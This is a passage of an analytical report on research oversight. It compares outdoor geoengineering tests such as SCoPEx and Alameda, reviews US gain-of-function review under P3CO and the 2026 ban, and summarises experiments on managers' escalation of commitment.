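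The committee members and the researchers also disagreed about their roles. Bedsworth mentions the question of whether the committee or the research team should lead the engagement. In 2021 the committee had said that it would itself conduct a listening exercise in Sweden. The scientists, who had little training for this work, would not have had to do it, but the committee would then have judged the project partly on its own work. Bedsworth wanted research teams to have as much expertise in social science as in engineering, so that they could use the advice they received. Talati acknowledges that some of the advice went unused.

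According to a UC Santa Cruz summary, the committee's members want a public body with the power to enforce its decisions, advised by a board of stakeholders, and an international component led by the United Nations Environment Assembly. The call for enforcement follows from their experience, since their own influence depended on other people's promises. The international component looks a long way off. As Jinnah and Dove recount, the Assembly's members failed in 2019 to agree even on commissioning an assessment of geoengineering. In 2024 they could not agree on a report about options for a public collection of existing information.

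One of the project's lead investigators took a different lesson from Sweden. Bedsworth quotes him as saying, "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". She worried that other researchers would reach the same conclusion, as a team in California already had.

### Alameda

Marine cloud brightening is a proposal to spray fine sea salt into low clouds over the ocean so that they reflect more sunlight. In spring 2024 researchers from the University of Washington, with support from SilverLining, began testing a sprayer on the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, on San Francisco Bay. They wanted to measure the size and dispersal of the salt particles. The University of Washington's *Cloud brightening study in California is halted by local officials* dates the start to 2 April.

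The organisers checked that they were complying with the law but did not arrange an outside review or consult the public beforehand. Jinnah and Dove quote a New York Times report that the organisers "kept the details tightly held" because they feared critics would try to stop them. It isn't clear how much the city knew. Jinnah and Dove write that city staff had given permission, but the City of Alameda says in *City responds to questions* that it learned of the experiment from the news. Talati's account, that officials did not know the experiment's full scope, might reconcile the two.

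The city told the researchers to stop, saying the spraying violated the museum's lease, and hired biology and hazardous materials consultants to assess it. Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment* reported that the consultants found little to no risk. Early on 5 June, the five council members voted unanimously to end the experiment, overruling staff who had found no danger, according to Karlamangla and Flavelle (2024) in the New York Times.

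City of Alameda's *City statement regarding small-scale atmospheric studies* gives the council's reasons. The researchers had not notified the city or the public before they started, and had not contacted the regional air and water quality agencies. Council members also wanted more analysis of the health effects, and disliked having the spraying so close to the public, especially young people. The complaints about notice and outreach would have applied even if the spray were completely safe. The other two concern safety, but the council wanted more reassurance than the consultants gave and did not identify an error in the consultants' work.

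In a statement reported by CBS News, the researchers replied that the studies were not designed to alter clouds or the weather. That was true of the test on the deck, but it didn't address the complaint about secrecy. A landlord may reasonably refuse even a harmless activity if the people running it kept it quiet. The council also had little to gain from approving the test after a long night of public comment, some of it from people on other continents.

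Talati takes SCoPEx and Alameda together as evidence for early and open governance. A cynic could take them as evidence for secrecy, since the Alameda team kept its plans quiet and sprayed at least some salt, while the more open SCoPEx team never flew its balloon. Two cases are too few to support either reading. In both, the experiment depended on someone who could stop it. The Swedish launch company could refuse to fly the balloon, and the city of Alameda could enforce a lease. If the Hornet's landlord had been willing to allow the test, the council would have needed some other way to stop it.

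### Twenty-one experiments compared

Low and colleagues screened 44 experiments that researchers or companies had carried out or announced between 1990 and about 2021, and studied 21 in depth. All involved technologies that were past the idea stage but not yet ready for demonstration. The team mainly chose experiments that had met visible controversy. They added some that had caused little trouble at the time but later became controversial, influenced other experiments or seemed instructive for future ones.

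For each case they asked how the organisers had designed and governed the experiment, who opposed it and why, how the organisers responded, and what the episode implied for later debate. They call this a qualitative comparative analysis, which treats a case as a combination of factors that together contribute to an outcome and doesn't estimate how much any single factor matters.

Ten of the 21 cases concern enhanced weathering, in which people spread crushed rock that binds carbon dioxide as it breaks down. Very few of these drew prominent criticism, although many of the teams did little to consult the public. The table covers nine of the more contested cases and adds Alameda. Four of them concern ocean fertilisation, in which ships release iron or other nutrients to feed plankton that absorb carbon.

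| Project | Outside review or permission | Who objected, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planktos, ocean fertilisation, 2007 | None described | Scientists and campaigners, beforehand | Cancelled |
| Climos, ocean fertilisation, 2008–09 | None described; the company wrote its own code of conduct | Scientists and campaigners, beforehand | Never carried out |
| Yuri Izrael's particle test, Russia, 2008 | Tacit support from the state | Foreign scientists, afterwards | Completed |
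| Lohafex, ocean fertilisation, 2009 | Independent rulings for German ministries | Campaigners, before completion | Paused, cleared and completed |
| E-PEACE, particles and clouds, 2011 | Academic procedures only | Other scientists, afterwards | Completed |
| SPICE, balloon and hose, 2011–12 | Stage-gate panel | Campaigners, beforehand | Cancelled |
| Haida Gwaii, ocean fertilisation, 2012 | Village council and community vote | Campaigners and scientists, afterwards | Completed; company later dissolved |
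| Great Barrier Reef, cloud brightening, 2020 | Environmental law and consent of the indigenous custodian | Scientists and campaigners, belatedly | First phase completed |
| SCoPEx, balloon, 2021 | Advisory committee | Campaigners and the Saami Council, beforehand | Cancelled |
| Alameda, salt spray, 2024 | None beforehand | City council and campaigners, after the start | Stopped |

Campaigners were involved in most of these cases, and they were often the same people. The protest against Planktos helped to create a network of groups that went on to fight other experiments. The ETC Group campaigned against the Haida Gwaii project, SPICE, SCoPEx and the reef trial. Campaigners sometimes tried to embarrass the host country. They accused Germany of breaking international guidelines with Lohafex, and in opposing SCoPEx they pointed to an environmental conference that Sweden was about to host.

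Scientists also objected to one another's work. Some distrusted geoengineering altogether, while others wanted to run their own experiments and feared that a maverick would discredit them. When the Haida Gwaii project became public, solar geoengineering researchers, who were struggling for acceptance themselves, denounced it as "rogue science".

The objections were rarely about local damage. Low and colleagues describe the physical risks of the small stratospheric tests as negligible, and conclude that opponents feared a "slippery slope" towards normalising and using the technology. Opponents of ocean fertilisation also objected to companies that hoped to sell carbon credits.

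Whether an experiment was completed correlates more closely with when opposition arose than with whether the experiment was reviewed. In four of the five completed experiments, critics objected after the work was done. Of the five projects that began before 2024 and faced organised opposition before they were finished, only Lohafex was completed. This suggests that a team gains a lot by going unnoticed until it has its data, which is uncomfortable for anyone who wants researchers to announce their plans.

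### Whether review made a difference

SPICE and SCoPEx, the projects with panels built specially for them, never flew. Outside review does not always end an experiment, though. German ministries halted Lohafex and sought independent rulings on its environmental impact and on international guidelines. The rulings favoured the experiment, and within weeks the scientists had resumed it and collected their data. They found that most of the carbon stayed out of the atmosphere only temporarily, which helped to end commercial interest in the method. Allowing the experiment therefore did more to discourage the technology than cancelling it would have.

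The Lohafex reviewers had questions they could settle, such as whether a patch of iron would harm the surrounding ocean or whether the plan complied with a guideline. SPICE and SCoPEx had to satisfy reviewers about engagement, with no set standard for how much was enough. This difference could plausibly explain the different results, but stratospheric particles also attract more opposition than any other method in the study, and that alone could account for them.

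The reef trial shows that researchers can get consent. Oksanen notes that they complied with Australian environmental law and got the agreement of the area's indigenous custodian, whose observer took part. They also presented the work as protecting a reef and never mentioned climate geoengineering, so it's hard to tell how much the consent contributed. Permission from one local body may not settle much anyway. On Haida Gwaii, only one of the two band councils had approved the project, and many residents later said it had been carried out in bad faith.

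Selection bias further weakens the comparison, because institutions appoint special panels for projects they expect to cause trouble. According to Talati, Harvard created its committee because the team openly called SCoPEx a geoengineering experiment. Reviewed projects could therefore fare worse than unreviewed ones even if review helps.

The choice of controversial cases adds a second distortion. A project that passes an ordinary review without causing a fuss is unlikely to enter the study, so reviewed projects look more likely to fail than they are. Unreviewed projects may look more likely to succeed than they are, because researchers usually hear of them when someone publishes the results. If ten teams skipped review, and four finished and published while six quietly gave up, a historian would find four projects, all successful. But teams that finish in secret and never publish would also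 be missing, which has the opposite effect, and nobody knows how many there are.

So we can't use these cases to estimate how much a review changes an experiment's odds. They are more useful for refuting general claims. Lohafex shows that a controversial experiment can pass an outside review, and Planktos and Alameda show that going without one doesn't protect an experiment.

### Private money and little publicity

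A committee like Harvard's has no authority over a company that has not sought such oversight. In 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in the Mexican state of Baja California. It did not need a university's approval or a research grant. The Mexican government responded only after the release, declaring in January 2023 that it would prohibit geoengineering. It cited a lack of consultation, among other reasons, and the company said it would stop operating in Mexico.

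Stardust Solutions, a better-funded case, has raised $60 million from investors to develop a particle that it intends to patent and sell to governments. Talati wrote in December 2025 that the company had no outside oversight, had published no peer-reviewed research and had shared no public information about its outdoor activity, though it promised papers for early 2026. Jinnah and Dove list a 2024 report with governance recommendations for the company, so it has at least considered the subject. Talati is a professional advocate for public oversight, but her complaint is about missing documents, and the company could refute it by publishing them.

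Public projects draw criticism because they are visible. Talati notes that a British programme with an oversight committee has attracted formal requests for information and criticism from prominent scientists, while Stardust received little attention until recently. In Atmos' *Shady Science*, she predicts "a much larger backlash down the road" against research that isn't open. The Alameda case supports her prediction, but E-PEACE is a counterexample. Its team released particles off the Californian coast without calling the work geoengineering, completed the experiment, and afterwards faced only complaints from colleagues.

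### British outdoor tests since 2024

Britain has returned to outdoor experiments through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds speculative research. Its £56.8 million programme on cooling the climate supports 22 teams. Talati counts five small outdoor experiments among their projects. While preparing the programme, ARIA promised an oversight committee, but Legal Planet's *An Ethical Framework for Climate Intervention Research* (2024) found it unclear how the committee would work. The committee now exists, and Talati is a member.

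This arrangement corrects some faults of the earlier ones. The members serve a whole programme, so they don't have to invent a framework for a single experiment that is already designed. The funder also controls the money, as the research councils did with SPICE. But the committee has no authority over anyone ARIA doesn't fund, and Talati describes its job as guiding governance and shaping norms, which sounds more like advice than a veto.

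A grant doesn't show that a test has passed its later gates. Talati's count of five refers to funded projects, and a British report from March 2026 describes the outdoor work as still to come. Neither is evidence that the committee has cleared a particular test, or that a team has run or dropped one. It is therefore too early to add the programme to the table as a success or a failure of review.

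ARIA is also working to become the first institution to adopt a voluntary scheme that DSG and three partner organisations are developing. According to DSG's *The Solar Geoengineering Research Governance Platform*, the scheme will offer a charter, public disclosure of funding and conflicts of interest, guidance on engagement and independent scientific review. It is explicitly not a regulator and won't issue permits. After SCoPEx, the committee's members had asked for something much stronger, a public body that could enforce its decisions.

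The March 2026 report, Hopkins Van Mil's *Solar radiation modification*, describes a public dialogue commissioned by the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), another British funder. In the autumn of 2025, 52 people who broadly reflected the British population spent more than 17 hours in four workshops and online, and heard from 19 specialists. Most participants had never heard of the subject, and some thought at first that it sounded like science fiction.

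Many ended up strongly supporting research, particularly with computer models, provided it followed ethical principles. They drew up six of these:

1. Do no harm to people or the environment.
2. Do not distract from cutting emissions.
3. Collaborate globally and fairly, under international oversight.
4. Inform and involve the public.
5. Put the public good and future generations first.
6. Be transparent and accountable.

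Participants disagreed about private research for profit, which some wanted to ban and others to regulate. Some explicitly supported small, carefully controlled outdoor tests, but large ones had little support, and many participants wanted global governance in place before any field trials. These views resemble the reluctant acceptance that researchers found among the public during SPICE. They create a difficulty for a review panel, because a team can show that its small experiment does no harm locally but can't supply the global governance that many participants wanted first.

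The dialogue mainly used NERC's own £10.5 million programme as its example, which consists entirely of computer modelling. Participants received information about ARIA, whose programme is more than five times as large and includes the outdoor tests, but they did not explore such tests in depth. Hopkins Van Mil recommends another round of deliberation to find out which kinds and sizes of outdoor experiment the public would accept, and under what governance.

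## Gain-of-function research: what official records and audits show

The SPICE and Harvard panels each reviewed one experiment, whereas the United States set up a standing review for a whole field, gain-of-function research on pathogens. Federal auditors later examined how that review had worked. From 2018 to 2024 a federal panel reviewed only four projects, and public records don't show whether dangerous projects were rare or officials seldom referred them. In July 2026 the government replaced this system with a ban and a new review body, which apparently had not started work by early December.

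### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets because their airways resemble those of humans. H5N1 sometimes infects people but does not pass easily from one person to another, and critics feared the altered virus might. The US health department had helped fund the work.

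Special scrutiny began only when the teams submitted their papers to journals. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended leaving out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. After seeing revised versions in March 2012, it changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Nature and Science published the papers within a few months. Flu researchers had meanwhile voluntarily stopped this kind of work until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

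Refusing to publish the ferret studies might have kept the method from a terrorist, but the viruses already existed and could still have escaped from a laboratory. It would also have withheld much of the benefit. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the literature on gain-of-function research in *High Risk Research* (2026). Two of its sources valued the ferret studies for identifying the types of mutation that could let H5N1 spread among people. Review at publication therefore came at the stage when it could do the least for safety and a refusal would sacrifice the most.

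### The 2014 funding pause

Two accidents at federal laboratories made the subject urgent again in the summer of 2014. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria they believed they had killed, and researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room. Both accidents cast doubt on how carefully even the best-equipped laboratories handled pathogens, though neither involved gain-of-function research.

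In October 2014 the government stopped funding gain-of-function experiments that it expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, identified 21 affected projects, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). The New York Times reported in December 2017 that NIH had made exceptions for ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS, before the pause ended.

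Scientists on two of the influenza projects kept their grants during the pause and spent the money on other research. This probably made the pause easier to accept. Unlike a funder, a regulator of private companies usually can't offer this option.

In 2016 the NSABB concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. It recommended a review by experts from several fields before the government funded such work, an advisory body designed for openness, and a way to oversee such work regardless of who paid for it. The government adopted the expert review in 2017, but much of GAO's later criticism concerns the other two recommendations.

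### How a proposal reached the panel

The health department's framework, known as P3CO (for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight"), added a review to the ordinary process for awarding grants. A proposal went through four steps:

1. Scientists reviewed its scientific merit.
2. If the agency was considering it for funding, staff decided whether to refer it. The test was whether they "reasonably anticipated" that it would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen.
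3. A group of officials from across the department assessed the risks, the benefits and the laboratory's ability to work safely.
4. The group sent a non-binding recommendation to the funding agency, which made the decision and wrote any conditions into the grant.

A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. It counted as enhanced if someone had increased its transmissibility or virulence. The framework excluded pathogens found in nature, however dangerous, as well as surveillance and vaccine development.

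The group applied eight criteria. Unlike the SPICE panel, the reviewers had to consider whether the benefits to society justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well, and whether the research was ethically justifiable.

In Senate testimony, former NIH official Carrie Wolinetz (2024) conceded that the American rules might be imperfect but said they were arguably "the most rigorous system of oversight of pathogen research in the world". That may well be true of the rules as written, but the criteria could protect people only if staff sent the right proposals to those applying them.

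### The four cases

The department's preparedness office, ASPR, coordinated the panel. ASPR's *Research Reviews* gives the outcome of every case.

| Project | Referred | Panel's conclusion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | Funded with conditions |
| Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | Funded with conditions |
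| A network of influenza research centres | 2019 | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | Agency funded only the rest |
| Undisclosed | 2024 | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | Agency funded none of it |

All four went through the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH. The first two had won funding in 2013, but the 2014 pause stopped the money for the disputed part of each. NIAID released that money in 2019, so the scientists waited more than four years for what amounted to a conditional approval. GAO found that the terms of both grants matched the panel's recommendations, including extra reporting, which is good evidence that the panel's advice shaped those terms.

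The third case is less clear because the official accounts differ. GAO wrote in 2023 that the panel had found the proposal acceptable with additional safeguards, and that NIH then funded a version without the enhanced pathogens. ASPR writes that the panel found the work with enhanced pathogens unacceptable as proposed. Both accounts might describe a conditional pass, but the published summaries are too short to tell. If both do, the scientists or NIH chose to drop the experiments rather than meet the conditions.

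Only the fourth case ended in a complete refusal, and the public knows least about it. The department doesn't publish proposals it declines to fund, so outsiders can't use its strictest decision to work out which research it would reject.

### Whether four cases is too few

GAO's 2026 audit reported that from December 2017 to June 2024, NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving pathogens and toxins on a federal list of dangerous agents. If each project ran for five years and was counted each year, there were roughly 260 to 390 different projects. Most research on a listed agent doesn't try to make it more dangerous, so these figures don't show that the panel missed hundreds of cases. But with that many projects, staff could have overlooked a few.

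The number of projects flagged also depends heavily on the definition. NIH identified 21 projects to pause in 2014, and only two of those later went to the P3CO panel. In 2025, under a broader definition, NIH suspended 40 projects, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. About half of the 40 concerned tuberculosis. The differences probably mostly reflect what officials were looking for rather than changes in how dangerous the research was.

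GAO's main criticism in 2023 was that the framework set no standard for "reasonably anticipated". One expert told the auditors that some people could read the phrase as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". Officials at the health department and the CDC agreed that the wording left room for interpretation. NIH officials said the criteria were clear enough, but GAO took the fact that NIAID had written its own guidance for staff as a sign that they weren't. That guidance told staff to refer a project when in doubt, which counts against the suspicion that NIAID was trying to limit referrals.

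In its March 2023 report, the NSABB also said the definition was too narrow. It objected to requiring that a pathogen be both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent, because research could create a serious pandemic risk without meeting both criteria. It recommended covering experiments that turn a less dangerous pathogen into a potential pandemic one, and ending the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work.

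A third explanation is more favourable to P3CO. Before referring a proposal, NIAID's committee could tell the scientists their options, which were to go to the panel, change or remove the risky part, or submit a new proposal. A scientist facing a long review of one experiment might reasonably drop it, in which case the framework would have prevented a dangerous experiment without adding to the count. Nobody has published how often this happened. These options may also have let some scientists reword a proposal to fall outside the definition, and AI developers could use the same tactic.

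The audits can't distinguish between these explanations. In 2023 GAO studied the files of the two projects that the panel had approved, one grant that NIH had never referred, and the written procedures. It also interviewed ten experts but said it could not generalise from their views. This was enough to find a gap in the rules. To estimate how many projects NIH should have referred but didn't, the auditors would have needed independent reviewers to classify a random sample of unreferred proposals without knowing NIH's decision. Neither GAO report describes such a test.

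### The EcoHealth grant

The unreferred grant in GAO's audit belonged to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied the risk of bat coronaviruses spreading to people and paid the Wuhan Institute of Virology for part of the work. NIH gave GAO two reasons for not referring the grant for P3CO review. It said the newly found bat viruses did not count as potential pandemic pathogens because nobody had shown that they could infect humans, and it did not expect the experiments to make them more virulent or transmissible in people.

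The first reason follows the definition but fits poorly with the purpose of the grant, which was to find out which viruses might infect people. A 2013 study, cited in GAO's later report, had already found a bat coronavirus that could infect human cells in the laboratory. That finding fell far short of showing that the virus could cause an epidemic, and NIH's reading was defensible. Still, the case shows how a definition based on known dangers can exclude research meant to discover new ones.

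NIH noticed a risk later, after EcoHealth reported in its second annual report that the researchers had built chimeras, viruses that combine parts of different viruses, from SARS-like strains. NIH then added a grant condition that required work on a chimera to stop if it outgrew the original virus by more than a set amount. This was a sensible small gate, but it relied on the researchers to report that they had reached the limit.

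The health department's inspector general audited these arrangements in January 2023 and found that NIH had not monitored the grants effectively or acted in time on some problems. EcoHealth had submitted one progress report almost two years late. In 2021, NIH had told Congress that EcoHealth failed to report promptly that mice infected with one chimeric virus had become sicker than those infected with the original virus. EcoHealth replied that it had already reported the data.

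U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* uses documents the campaign group obtained through a lawsuit. It describes informal deliberations by an NIH committee that let the experiments proceed. The group opposes this kind of research and chose what to emphasise, but the emails usefully supplement the audits because auditors mostly see the recorded decision, not the discussion that led to it.

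The inspector general's findings matter because, when staff decide that a project needs no special review, they and the grantee are left to spot any later change in the risk, and here both were slow. The findings do not establish where COVID-19 came from, which remains disputed. The viruses in the grant were only distant relatives of the one that caused the pandemic.

### Unnamed reviewers and private laboratories

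The health department did not publish the names or qualifications of the P3CO reviewers. The panel's chair told GAO that this protected the reviewers' privacy and safety, and officials said that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. Protecting reviewers is a serious reason to withhold their names, but a weaker reason to withhold the panel's mix of expertise, which NIH describes for its ordinary grant reviewers. GAO reported that the secrecy had prevented it from judging whether the panel was technically competent.

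The chair told GAO that the members were health department officials. They were outside the project and worked separately from the institute that wanted to fund it, but they and the institute were part of the same department. P3CO was therefore closer to an internal review than to an outside panel like the one for SPICE.

Government oversight largely did not cover privately funded work. P3CO applied only to applications for the department's funding. A separate programme regulates anyone who holds a listed agent, whoever funds them, but its list has gaps. The CDC left the COVID-19 virus off the list because reporting requirements would have burdened hospitals and testing laboratories during the pandemic. In November 2021 the agency listed certain chimeras of that virus and the original SARS virus, after an official at a research institution volunteered that the institution was planning such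 work. Scientists at Boston University later combined two strains of the COVID-19 virus, which the new listing did not cover.

White House officials could not tell GAO how much research on enhanced pathogens was privately funded. The 2017 rules were based on the understanding that the government paid for most of it. That may have been true, but nobody was collecting the data needed to see whether it changed.

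GAO could only recommend improvements. In 2023 it asked the department to define "reasonably anticipated" and to publish more about the panel. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, and by December 2025 it had not taken either step. Agencies had implemented all but nine of GAO's 58 recommendations on pathogen research over the previous decade, but those nine included the ones that would have changed who got reviewed.

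### From review to prohibition

The White House first tried to repair the system with new rules, issued in May 2024, that would have sent more studies to special review (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) quote the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's policy, who gave the rules an A minus. He found them much clearer but was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the research under review.

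The rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to replace them and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH carried out the suspension through a June notice, *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research in Accordance with the Executive Order* (2025). According to the University of Maine's summary for its scientists, NIH would end its support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest at least until a new policy was in place.

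The replacement policy took over a year. Reason (2025) reported in September that the order's deadlines had passed without a policy. It quoted Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor and was disappointed by the delay. The White House released the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, on 28 July.

The policy prohibits federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if it could also have seriously harmful consequences for society. The outcomes are:

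- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from reversed versions of natural molecules;
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it;
- making it resist treatment or evade detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

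The government may fund research that might "potentially" lead to one of these outcomes, once a new independent third-party body has reviewed it to ensure that it doesn't fall under the ban. The ban doesn't cover purely computational research, even when software designs a new agent, unless the work involves a foreign entity of concern. But the policy would cover a proposal to make that agent in a laboratory.

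The table compares the new arrangement with P3CO.

| | P3CO | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts a referral | Staff at the funding agency | The researcher, who must declare in writing whether the work is covered; the agency checks |
| Main question for reviewers | Do the benefits justify the risks? | Does the work stay outside the banned category? |
| Reviewers | Department officials, unnamed | Officials and experts, named |
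| Who decides | Funding agency | Funding agency |
| Check on work that nobody refers | None specified | The body may audit up to 25% of "not covered" declarations a year |
| Privately funded work | Outside the framework | Institutions with federal life-science money must report it; others are only encouraged to apply similar oversight |

The audit power is the most promising change, because checking a random sample of the "not covered" declarations could finally produce an estimate of how many risky projects escape referral. Researchers also have a stronger reason to declare their work, because those who make a false declaration can lose their federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. Some will probably declare harmless projects to be safe, so the body could receive far more than the four cases P3CO handled.

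The review body still only makes recommendations. The U.S. Congress' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a Senate bill, would instead create a Life Sciences Research Security Board. According to GAO, the bills introduced that spring would give such a board the power to approve funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists several options for lawmakers, including independent review, an outright ban, and limits on where the work can take place. Extending the prohibition to all private research would also take an act of Congress, according to the policy.

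### Whether the ban is in force

Counted from 20 July, the deadlines were 18 October for agencies to set up the review body and 17 November for them to issue guidance to research institutions. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* therefore projected implementation in mid-November.

The review body seems to have missed its deadline. In early December, ASPR's page still said only that a federally funded research centre would run the body, with details to follow "at a later date". NIH does not appear to have issued its own guidance either, though an agency notice is easy to miss. Another passage of the policy gives departments 180 days, until 16 January 2027, so they could argue that the guidance isn't late yet.

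The projects that NIH flagged in 2025 remain paused until both the guidance and the review body exist, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Some have therefore waited about a year and a half, with no panel that could clear them. The SPICE testbed stalled in a similar way. When work stops by default, a government can halt it for a long time by not finishing the review process, and no official has to defend a refusal.

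### Objections and replies

Researchers who want stricter rules have also criticised the policy. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch telling a reporter that its implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". He had cautiously supported the 2025 order, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported at the time, but other experts were already calling its wording vague.

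The policy addresses part of this complaint. It treats research as having "the potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and it excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. GAO had asked for roughly this kind of standard in 2023. But the policy doesn't define "substantial risk", the phrase that separates banned research from research that may go to review. A footnote adds that any contribution to medical countermeasures "should be weighed" against the possible harm. Anyone applying the ban must therefore still compare benefits with risks, a judgement that a flat prohibition might seem to remove.

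Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. ASM (2026), the professional society for microbiologists, argues that its broad categories would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports similar worries among biosafety experts. The suspended projects give these objections some support. Huxiu notes that they included research on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. However, those suspensions came under the 2025 order, and the new body might clear many of the projects if it ever considers them.

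NIH director Jay Bhattacharya (2026) defended the ban in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, saying that the banned research could significantly endanger American lives and promising strong and transparent oversight of the rest. The policy states that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. Its supporters can argue that a clear refusal to fund the worst experiments is better than review by the P3CO panel, which met four times in six years. However, the panel did turn down the risky part of two of the four projects it reviewed.

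The two sides disagree most about the research's benefits. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed for its 2026 report said that it had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the experts split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments. Most of GAO's sources agreed that the work could cause a catastrophe. None identified an outbreak that had definitely resulted from it, although one expert attributed COVID-19 to such research "beyond a reasonable doubt" and another thought a laboratory accident was possible.

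The records can't show whether a ban or a better-run review would save more lives, because the benefits are disputed and the harm is mostly hypothetical. Allen Segal, a senior ASM official, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting the work. That would reduce the chance of an accident but do little about the NSABB's concern in 2011 that someone might misuse the published results.

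## Experiments on how managers decide to stop a project

People who have begun a project tend to keep funding it after bad news, and a gate has little value if the people deciding at it do the same. Researchers in management and marketing have studied this tendency, called escalation of commitment, since the 1970s in experiments with invented products. Such experiments can repeat a decision under different conditions, whereas nobody can rerun SPICE without its panel to see whether the balloon flies.

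### The valve company

Much of the evidence comes from experiments about a fictional firm, the Quality Valve Company. Participants first decide whether the company should spend $2.5 million on machinery for an improved truck emissions valve. The forecasts are good, and nearly every participant chooses to launch. Two years later the valve has a much smaller market share than expected, and the company can either keep making it or withdraw it and sell the equipment. The figures show that withdrawing it is worth more.

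*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested senior executives on an earlier version of this problem. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that between 45% and 100% of those executives kept the product, depending on the condition, while all 20 academic experts who saw the financial information chose to stop. In the control condition, 27 of 41 executives stopped and about a third kept a losing product, so some of the persistence is probably ordinary misjudgement rather than attachment to the project.

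Boulding and colleagues then tried five decision aids. Better information did not help much. Asking executives to commit at launch to a stopping rule of their own did not help much either, and some ignored their rule when the time came. Committing to a predetermined rule worked better, and handing the decision to someone new had a marginally larger effect. No aid brought persistence down to the level of the control group.

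Later work also suggests that escalation depends on who set the goal. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) summarises two experiments from 2024, with 208 participants, in which people escalated most when pursuing goals they had set themselves, less with goals assigned to them, and least with goals they had inherited.

### Involvement or optimism

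Escalation has several explanations, which call for different remedies. A manager who launched a product may understand the bad news but carry on to avoid losing face, or her involvement may make her read the news too favorably. In either case, a colleague who had no part in the launch should decide better. But the manager may also carry on because she thought highly of the product beforehand and hasn't revised her opinion enough. A colleague who had read the same optimistic forecasts could then make the same mistake.

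Biyalogorsky and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these explanations. They recruited 142 people, about two-thirds of them full-time MBA students and the rest midlevel managers. People in one group made the launch decision themselves, were told that success would probably put them on the fast track to senior management, and then ran the product. People in the other group gave anonymous opinions to a boss, who made the decision. They then spent two years on a different project before coming back to help with the review.

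Twelve people were excluded because they had rejected the launch or probably would have. Of the remaining 130, 68 (52%) stayed with the failing valve. Participants' earlier optimism affected how they read the new evidence, and those who had been more hopeful at the start judged the poor market share more favourably. Participants also tended to give a factor less weight when the news about it was bad and more when it was good, although the analyst's report had given market share 70% of the weight and market growth only 8%, and nothing in the later information altered this.

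The researchers concluded that optimism, not involvement, led people to continue. The role of optimism is well supported, but the evidence against involvement is weaker. In their regression, having made the launch decision multiplied the odds of continuing by about 2.3. When they controlled for participants' updated beliefs, the figure was still about 2.2, though no longer statistically significant. With 130 participants, that loss of significance is weak evidence that involvement doesn't matter. The experiment does show that people can escalate without having made the original decision. This is a problem for outside panels, whose members usually learn about a project from the people who want to do it.

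In *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?* (1998), Schmidt and Calantone proposed that managers would be more reluctant to end innovative projects than incremental ones, perhaps because innovative projects are more exciting. Nickel and colleagues cite Schmidt and Calantone's 2002 paper for the finding that managers often persist with struggling projects, especially innovative ones, despite mounting costs and poor projections.

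### When a stopping rule backfires

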